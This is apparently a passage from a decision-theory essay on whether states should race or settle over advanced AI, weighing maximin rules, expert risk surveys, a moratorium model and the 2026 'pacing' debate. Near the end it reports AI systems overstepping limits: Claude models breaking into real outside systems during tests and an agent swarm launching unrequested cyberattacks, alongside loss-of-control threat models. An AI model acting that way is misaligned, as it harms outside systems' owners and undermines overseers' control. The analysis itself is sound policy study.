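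If taken seriously, the three-in-a-million limit fits poorly with the remark about slavery. Someone who followed maximin would have no use for the limit, because they would treat a risk of three in a million the same as one of three in ten. Someone who maximised expected utility could use it, but only if they thought extinction was far worse than a Nazi victory. For example, if giving up the bomb would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by one percentage point, stopping at a three-in-a-million risk of extinction would make sense only if extinction was at least about 3,300 times as bad.

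### Ranking extinction against tyranny

Compton's remark about slavery ranks two disasters without putting a number on either, and maximin can use that ranking. In the standard example, suppose that racing can end in extinction, still worth 0, and that betrayal after a settlement means living under the rival's rule. Settlement's worst outcome is better than racing's if life under that rule is worth 10, but worse if the rule is permanent tyranny and worth less than extinction.

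| Value of betrayal | Worst outcome of racing | Worst outcome of settlement | Maximin picks | Settlement under maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0 | 0 | Neither | 64 |
| 10 (less bad) | 0 | 10 | Settlement | 66 |
| −10 (worse) | 0 | −10 | Racing | 62 |

Maximin depends only on which of the two disasters is worse, while their order hardly affects maxmin expected utility. Under the latter rule, racing scores 70 in every row, and settlement would overtake it only if betrayal were worth more than 30. The unanimity rule still gives no ranking in any of the three rows. So a government that takes its probabilities seriously, even as ranges, needs to know how much worse one disaster is than the other, because knowing only which is worse is little help.

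The argument for ranking extinction as the worst outcome is that people can recover from nearly anything else. Some researchers think destroying humanity's whole future is far worse than a disaster that kills most people but leaves survivors able to rebuild, a view Phillips-Robins calls at least plausible. Tyrannies have ended before, as Nazi rule in Germany did after twelve years. An occupied country still has its people and some chance of freeing itself.

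That argument weakens if the tyranny is permanent. Advanced AI might let a ruler watch everyone and do without soldiers or officials who could refuse orders, which would remove some of the usual ways that tyrannies end. But even a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction only if most lives under it were so bad that it would be better if nobody lived at all. Some conceivable regimes, with cruelty on a vast scale and no escape, would meet that condition, but a world in which a foreign power sets the rules and people otherwise live ordinary lives would not.

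Willingness to die for freedom doesn't show that tyranny is worse than extinction either, since people who risk their lives in a war of liberation usually expect others to survive and enjoy the result. A government may also rank the outcomes by what happens to itself. Its leaders could lose everything under a rival's rule even if most of their citizens did not. If two rivals both reason this way, both will race, because each treats the other's victory as the worst outcome.

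Ranking the two disasters breaks the tie only if racing risks just extinction and settling risks just tyranny. But a state that races can lose and fall under a rival's tyranny, and a rival that cheats on a settlement can build a misaligned system that causes extinction. Racing and settling then have the same worst case, whichever disaster is worse.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could have ignited the atmosphere just as an American one could. Accepting Nazi rule would therefore not have guaranteed humanity's survival. The Germans had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without end, and Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Hitler joked that the scientists might one day set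 the globe on fire. The worry did not stop the German project, which stayed small because its physicists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war.

One could also try to rank the same disaster by who causes it. Some defenders of precaution argue that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it, which would make extinction by one's own machine worse than extinction by a treaty partner's. Steel replies that a regulation is itself an action, so a government is responsible for the harm its regulations do. A treaty is an action too, but the reply is weaker here because the partner that cheats does the harm and the government only gave it the opportunity. Either way, maximin ranks outcomes by how bad they are, regardless of who is to blame, so it treats the two as equal because everyone dies in both.

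### Leaving out far-fetched dangers

What ended the atmospheric scare was a calculation, and it worked on both sides of the choice at once. If air cannot burn, neither an American nor a German bomb can ignite it. The remaining fear was that Hitler would have the bomb and nobody else would, and Ord thinks that racing was a reasonable way to prevent that. (Strict maximin would still have tied the options, because the United States might have raced and come second.)

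A decision maker can turn this into a general rule by setting a plausibility threshold, a minimum level of evidence or probability, and ignoring any danger that falls below it. Stephen Gardiner's restricted version of maximin includes such a threshold. It counts only credible threats, so nobody can block a policy by inventing a disaster that it might conceivably cause. Without a threshold, maximin ranks almost any two options as equally bad, because either one could conceivably end the world.

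Steel objects that the dangers of the precaution may pass the threshold too. That was the case in 1942, when the fear of igniting the air and the fear of a German bomb both passed any sensible test. A leading physicist had proposed a mechanism for igniting the air, and Germany had discovered fission and started a nuclear project. Neither danger turned out to be real, since the air could not burn and Germany never came close to a bomb. A threshold can only be applied to the evidence available at the time, and that evidence can be wrong about both dangers.

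Suppose maximin counts a danger in the standard example only if its highest admitted probability is above the threshold. That probability is 30% for racing and 20% for settlement. With any threshold below 20%, both dangers count and the options tie. From 20% up to but not including 30%, only the danger of racing counts, so settlement wins by 80 to 0. At 30% or more, neither danger counts and racing wins by 100 to 80. Maximin therefore favors one option only if the government ignores a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

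No serious threshold is anywhere near that high. Kent discusses the "asteroid test", which some physicists and officials proposed when they considered whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He calculates that consistency with existing radiation policy would require a limit a million times stricter, even if future generations counted for nothing. Phillips-Robins goes further and wants agencies to stop dismissing risks merely because they fall below an arbitrary probability.

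The usual objection to thresholds is that they reintroduce probabilities. People turn to maximin because they cannot say how likely the outcomes are, but a threshold requires them to judge whether an outcome's probability exceeds some number. That is easier than giving an exact probability, but they may still be unable to do it. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, show that this judgment becomes harder once people admit that their estimates might be wrong.

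Suppose an adviser puts a risk at one in a billion and is 90% sure of that figure. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 in a billion, so the adviser's doubt makes the danger look smaller. One could instead multiply the chance of safety by 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance of harm, too high to ignore under any threshold. Carter and Peterson agree that the second method errs toward caution, as defenders of precaution want, but they see no principled reason for choosing it. The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen had suggested choosing it because people who propose a risky activity should have to prove it safe. Carter and Peterson reply that this settles who must supply the evidence, but not how to combine it.

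Ordinary probability theory can combine an estimate with the chance that it is wrong, but this also requires knowing the risk if it is wrong. Ord's example of a major error is the 1954 Castle Bravo test. Scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons, but the explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, but after Castle Bravo he is not confident that it was. If it was 1%, and an error would have left a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition, the total risk was ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. A government that could defend such numbers would not need maximin.

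A defender of thresholds can avoid some of this by asking for evidence instead of a probability. The test could be whether anyone has described a mechanism that the relevant experts cannot rule out. Atmospheric ignition met this test in July 1942 and stopped meeting it once physicists had done the calculations, and nobody had to agree on a probability. This seems the best version of a threshold, but it is hard to decide how much evidence to demand. Carter and Peterson imagine an experimental reactor that might kill ten people or ten billion. It would be strange to require equally strong evidence in both cases before acting. But if the standard drops as the harm grows, someone has to judge the harm first, and people with different interests judge it differently. A government that thinks tyranny is worse than extinction would then accept weaker evidence of a rival's plans than of misalignment.

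Experts also disagree about which assumption is conservative when the evidence is thin. In 1939 Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the chain reaction, thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Ord reports the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers called it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety experts called it conservative to assume that progress would be faster.

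### Which AI dangers would pass

A misalignment catastrophe passes the test of mechanism because developers cannot set a system's goals directly and have no equivalent of LA-602. Konopinski and his colleagues could exaggerate every uncertain quantity and still show that energy losses exceeded gains, because they understood the forces between nuclei well. Nobody has a theory of AI training that would support a similar argument about what a superintelligence will try to do.

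The danger that a cheat secretly builds a misaligned system also passes the threshold. It may be less likely than a disaster in an open race, because someone must cheat and the hidden project must then go wrong, but that difference doesn't matter under a threshold rule once both dangers are above the threshold. Suppose the chance of cheating is one in ten and the hidden project is as dangerous as the race modelled by Roussel and colleagues, who use a figure of 15%. The combined chance is 1.5%, which is 5,000 times Compton's limit.

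It is also credible that a rival would use advanced AI to dominate others, and Phillips-Robins lists authoritarianism enabled by technology among the risks that could threaten humanity's future. But the ranking that favours racing depends on a stronger claim, that such rule would last forever and be worse than extinction, and there is much less support for that. If that claim is not credible enough to meet the threshold, the ranking loses its basis. The worst credible outcome is then extinction, which is possible under both options.

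Some AI dangers would be too implausible to count, such as a superintelligence finding a way to ignite the atmosphere, for the reasons Weaver and Wood gave. A hobbyist building superintelligence on a few home computers is probably also too implausible for now, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because the computing power needed for a given ability is estimated to fall to a third of its previous level each year. Leaving out these dangers is sensible, but it does not help us choose between racing and settling.

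## A proposed moratorium on superintelligence: how the verdict depends on the probabilities admitted

If the dangers of racing and of settling are both credible enough to count, a government needs some idea of how likely each is. Arguments about slowing AI often rest on a single estimate. In a May 2026 model, Roussel and colleagues put the risk of racing at 15% and conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. They published their formulas, so anyone can try a different number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

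### How the model works

Critics of a moratorium say that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both will race even if both would gain from stopping. Roussel and colleagues answer that this depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. In their model, two states each decide once, to race or to pause, and four quantities determine which choice suits them:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and economic size. It is 0 when the states are level.
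- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If C is 4, a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The larger σ is, the less a head start helps.

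If both states choose the same policy, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when they are level. Racing adds r/σ to a state's Δ/σ, but the state then runs a risk r of losing control if it wins. With r at 15% and σ at 0.1, racing against an equal rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Comparing expected values then gives two cut-offs for C. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

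C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is its chance of losing when both choose the same policy. If its rival races, it does better by pausing only when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

The second cut-off is normally higher, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose and still suffers if the winner loses control.

The cut-offs divide the possibilities into four "worlds". Roussel and colleagues show them as charts, and the figures here are calculated from their formulas. For two evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the cut-offs are 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states race (Preemption). If C is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). If C is between the two, each state does what it expects the other to do (Trust).

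The fourth world, Subversion, requires a clear leader. Suppose the leader's head start gives it an 88% chance of winning when both sides choose the same policy. The leader will then pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4. The laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. If C is 2, for example, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

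Pausing becomes easier when winning is less certain or worth less. For the level states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the cut-offs to 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing W to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues explain the 15% in a footnote. They say that typical estimates for human extinction are about 5%, but that a permanent loss of control is more likely than extinction. They cite two surveys in support. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

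The 15% can't be calculated from these numbers, because the 38% to 51% is a share of respondents rather than a probability, and the 31% includes outcomes that are merely bad. It is a reasonable enough guess, since the mean answer to one of Grace and colleagues' questions was 16.2%. But the median answer to that question was 5%, and using it would have cut the assumed risk to a third.

A bigger problem is that the model requires the chance that a state loses control if it races and wins, but Grace and colleagues asked about "future AI advances" in general. The answers therefore cover all futures, including those with a race and those with a treaty. A researcher who thinks a race would be very dangerous, but expects governments to prevent one, could honestly answer 5%.

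### A range instead of 15%

Roussel and colleagues do not report results for other risks, so the table below puts 5% and 30% into their formulas for two level states, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Each entry is the value of C above which a state does better by pausing.

| Risk of racing | Rival pauses | Rival races | Rival pauses, speed fixed | Rival races, speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
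| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the "rival races" column, which uses the model as written, a state surprisingly becomes less willing to pause while its rival races as racing becomes more dangerous, because the model uses r for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. When r is 30%, a racing rival is so fast that a state which pauses has only a 5% chance of winning.

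That makes sense if r measures how many safety checks a racer skips. But a government that is unsure how hard AI is to control does not think the difficulty makes its rival faster. The last two columns suit that government better because they change only the danger and keep the speed gained by racing at the level the model gives for 15%.

Take a state for which C is 4. With speed fixed, it races whatever its rival does if the risk is 5%, matches its rival's choice if the risk is 15%, and pauses whatever its rival does if the risk is 30%. One range of probabilities therefore covers three of the four worlds. The unanimity rule gives such a state no advice. Maxmin expected utility recommends pausing, because racing is at its worst when the risk is 30% and pausing is never worse there. (A state that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as extinction has a C of 0, and it races in every row of the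 table.)

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now think loss of control would be more harmful than they used to. Their evidence includes open letters, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. But people may worry more because they think a catastrophe would be worse (a change in C) or because they think it is more likely (a change in r), and a poll about worry can't distinguish between the two.

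### What surveys and forecasters have asked

The largest set of probability estimates from AI researchers is still from 2023. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". In 2023, 1,321 respondents gave a probability for AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

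Critics think the survey makes researchers look more worried than they are, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This defends the median well, but a worst-case rule uses only the highest answers, which could still come from a few unusually worried people.

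Forecasters have given lower probabilities for a differently defined disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts, successful forecasters and the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert estimate of the chance by 2100 is 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, and 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. These figures come closer to measuring the risk of racing because they depend on the speed of progress, although AI could advance quickly without a race.

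Experts have also estimated how much precautions would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, those who rated misalignment gave a 17% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a 9% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions.

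But catastrophic harm in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less than the loss of humanity's future. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), reports that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes" from AI within five years, and gives the thresholds only further down. A minister who read only the 10 per cent figure could easily mistake it for a probability of extinction.

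The estimate depends as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question as in the researcher survey, gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and their version of the question added the word "unimpeded".

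Individual experts give even higher estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several, including 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because of that condition, Williams's figure is the closest of these to an estimate of the risk of racing.

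A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threat is not their main worry. This is consistent with the other surveys, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry.

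Debate has done little to narrow disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts spent months debating such questions. By Hadshar's account, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and AI experts put it at 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later discussion among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

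### How one estimate can decide

In the standard example, maxmin expected utility switches from racing to settlement once the highest admitted risk of racing passes 36%, so a single extreme estimate can change the verdict. If 1,320 experts put the risk at 5% and one put it at 40%, racing would be valued at 60, the same as if all 1,321 had said 40%, and settlement would be preferred because it is valued at 64.

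Some published estimates are above 36% and others are below it. The table keeps settlement at 64 and treats each estimate as the risk of racing. This is a generous reading, because most of them estimate something else.

| What the government admits | Highest risk of racing | Value of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer in the 2023 researcher survey | 100% | 0 | Settlement |
| The middle 90% of those answers | 70% | 30 | Settlement |
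| The medians of both groups in the adversarial collaboration | 20% | 80 | Racing |
| The single figure of Roussel and colleagues | 15% | 85 | Racing |
| The medians of both groups in the 2022 tournament | 12% | 88 | Racing |
| The median expert in 2026, for slow and rapid AI | 10% | 90 | Racing |

The verdict depends most on whether the government admits individual opinions or only each group's median. None of the medians is above 20%, and below that level racing would win even against an unbreakable settlement, which is worth 80. If only medians were admitted, estimates of betrayal would therefore make no difference to the decision.

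Admitting every answer is the simplest policy and the hardest to defend. Some respondents misread questions or type 100% to make a point, and one such answer would make racing worth 0. That would favour settlement, but if the government also admitted every answer about betrayal, somebody would say that betrayal was certain to end in catastrophe, and both options would be worth 0.

If the government trims the extreme answers, it has to decide how many to trim. Dropping the 5% of researchers with the highest answers leaves a maximum of 70%, and dropping the top half leaves a maximum of 5%. The recommendation changes from settling to racing somewhere between those two cutoffs. Trimming also removes opinions because they are rare, even if the people who hold them have the best arguments.

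Forecasters have track records, but they earned them on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting the end of civilisation. Using a group's median also hides the disagreement that the set of priors was meant to represent. A government that relied on one median would be back to maximising expected utility with a single prior.

A formal model makes the assumptions visible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, breaks the danger into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. With six steps, the overall probability is under 2% if each step has a probability of 50%, and 53% if each has a probability of 90%. A government that is unsure of every step can therefore end up with a range as wide as the one it started with, although it can now identify which step is in dispute.

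The best test is probably whether the person giving an estimate can explain, step by step, why a race would be that dangerous. That would exclude careless answers without excluding people for being unusual. It would be hard to exclude every figure above 36% this way, since Irving and Williams have both worked at leading AI companies and others in the field make detailed arguments for high risk. Maxmin expected utility would then favour settlement, unless someone could defend a similarly high estimate for betrayal.

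Some critics reject all the estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such figures is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios. If they are right, low estimates are as baseless as high ones. A government that accepted this could not rule out any risk between 0% and 100% for either option, so its worst-case rule would again rank the two equally. AI Impacts replies, much as Phillips-Robins does, that any policy is a bet, and prefers researchers' informed guesses to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

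The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026, according to its *AI and the Future of National Security*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. Each respondent applied their own limit, which might be 1% for one and 40% for another, so a government cannot use the result to decide which probabilities to admit.

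On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 researchers' question to a large collection of language models, and the middle 90% of answers from the 241 he analysed fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. A government that admitted only those answers would race. The agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on much the same writing and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers also rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

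### What the theorem leaves open

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem cannot say which of these methods is right, because it works back from a person's choices to the set, and a government that has not yet chosen has only the evidence to go on. What the theorem does guarantee is that exactly one set fits any choices that meet its conditions. (The set must be closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and every blend of its members.)

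Suppose two governments read the same surveys. One acts as if the risk of catastrophe from racing could be as high as 30%, and races. The other acts as if it could be as high as 40%, and settles. Both can satisfy every condition in the theorem. The theorem can show that a government's choices are inconsistent with each other, but not that its set of probabilities is too wide or too narrow for the evidence.

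Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't specify where a single prior comes from either, but someone forming one can give an extreme opinion a small weight. For example, a 40% estimate weighted at 1% and a 5% estimate weighted at 99% average to 5.35%. Maxmin expected utility doesn't weight estimates, so a single estimate can decide the verdict if it is in the set and has no effect if it is left out. This gives both sides of a dispute a reason to fight over which estimates to include.

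### Why estimates of betrayal are scarcer

None of the surveys above asked how likely a settlement is to end in catastrophe. The question is harder to write, because the answer depends on a treaty that does not exist and on how well inspectors could enforce it. Respondents would also need to know about both AI and arms control. The historical record is little help, because a breach that stayed secret would not appear in it.

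The nearest evidence is a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, more than 80% of whom expected AI governance to be fragmented by 2035. This suggests that a settlement will be hard to reach, but it doesn't show how likely the parties would be to keep one.

The model by Roussel and colleagues can supply part of an estimate. If both states pause, the risk of catastrophe in the model is zero. If one keeps pausing while an equal rival races, the rival wins 82% of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases, so the chance of catastrophe is about 12%. The risk under a settlement would be that 12% multiplied by the chance that the rival cheats, which is below the 20% in the standard example even if the rival is certain to cheat.

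But a secret project could be more dangerous than an open one. If it lost control 30% of the time and was as fast as an open one, the risk under a settlement would reach 20% when the chance of cheating was about four in five. The model cannot be used to estimate how likely cheating is, and it leaves out a third country that never joined the settlement.

The shortage of estimates affects the verdict because adding an estimate can lower an option's worst-case value but never raise it. Thousands of people have estimated the danger of AI, but hardly anyone has estimated the risk of betrayal, so the worst-case value of racing has had many more chances to fall. If researchers surveyed specialists about betrayal and the middle 90% of answers also reached 70%, the value of settlement would fall from 64 to 24, below the 30 for racing. Such a survey could therefore reverse the recommendation to settle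 in the second row of the table above.

### Whether AI misbehaviour narrows the range

New evidence should help. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they had recklessly ignored signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. IST's survey had closed before the recent incidents, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure they would have influenced the answers.

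It is less clear that they would have brought the answers closer together. Someone who already feared misalignment can point to systems that pursued a task past the limits their makers intended, while someone less worried can reply that the developers found the problem and nobody died. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, as saying that "the risk from present models is low", but he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

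Early incidents can even lower some estimates of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

Evidence can widen a range of risk estimates. Suppose that racing carries a 40% risk if AI is hard to align and a 5% risk if it is easy. A government whose priors put the chance of "hard" anywhere between 0% and 71% has a range of 5% to 30% for the risk of racing, as in the standard example. Now suppose that an incident occurs that is twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Updating each prior by Bayes' rule raises the top of the range to 34%. The bottom stays at 5%, because a prior of 0% remains at 0% whatever the evidence. A second incident of the same strength would raise the top to almost 37%, enough to make settlement the better choice.

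This result assumes that settlement's own risk stays the same. But if alignment is hard, a secret project that breaks the treaty is also more dangerous. If the same two incidents raised the highest admitted risk of settlement from 20% to 22%, settlement would fall to 62.4 and racing would stay ahead at 63.2. New evidence favours settlement under this rule only if it makes racing look worse by more than it makes a broken treaty look worse.

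## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI: how each side can steer the rule

Each side of a dispute has a reason to fight over which risks a government includes in its set. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their critics were having a similar argument about "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most capable (frontier) AI systems so that safety work can keep up. Some versions of pacing need only a few American companies to cooperate, while others need a treaty with China, which would be a settlement with a rival.

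Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a choice between slowing down at the risk of falling behind and pressing ahead at the risk of losing control. Most people in the dispute accept that both dangers are real but tend to describe one in much more detail. They may do so in good faith, since people study the danger that worries them most. This imbalance still affects a worst-case rule, which uses only the worst estimate that the government has agreed to consider for each option.

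### Which disaster each side stresses

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence open letter. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes it as a request for Washington's help in developing a "verifiable brake" on AI. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories want tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so they need not think it is necessary now.

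The signatories who explained why they signed stressed loss of control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The only part of the letter that deals with betrayal is the request that the brake be verifiable.

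*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

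Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the risk. In this plan he plays down the danger of falling behind, because he expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead.

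He gives that danger more weight in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it very small. In the standard example, a careful developer can lower p, the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. Anthropic acted on this idea by delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

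In November, Amodei plays down the misalignment risk that would remain after a slowdown at home. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause at once and negotiate an international deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This plan stresses misalignment. It includes a response if China refuses to sign, but if China signed and secretly cheated, that response would not begin until somebody noticed.

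On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman worry that careful labs will fall behind careless ones, and say that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman stress loss of control and play down betrayal, even though OpenAI can't promise that no other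 lab will build a dangerous system.

Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. He conceded that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the score does not capture.

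Kaplan's answer is mainly about unsupervised self-improvement and a limit that fails even though nobody breaks it, and less about a rival who hides a whole project. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity could let through. Among downloadable reasoning models, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as ability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading labs' private models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

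Critics of pacing often cite competition with China. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral US slowdown would give China the lead. Anthropic itself has argued, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must stay ahead. Amodei once thought that even a joint slowdown by democracies was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce a deal with them. Public support would not remove that difficulty. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, and explains why slowing down unilaterally would not work.

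Arguments of this kind stress the risk that a rival wins and play down the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

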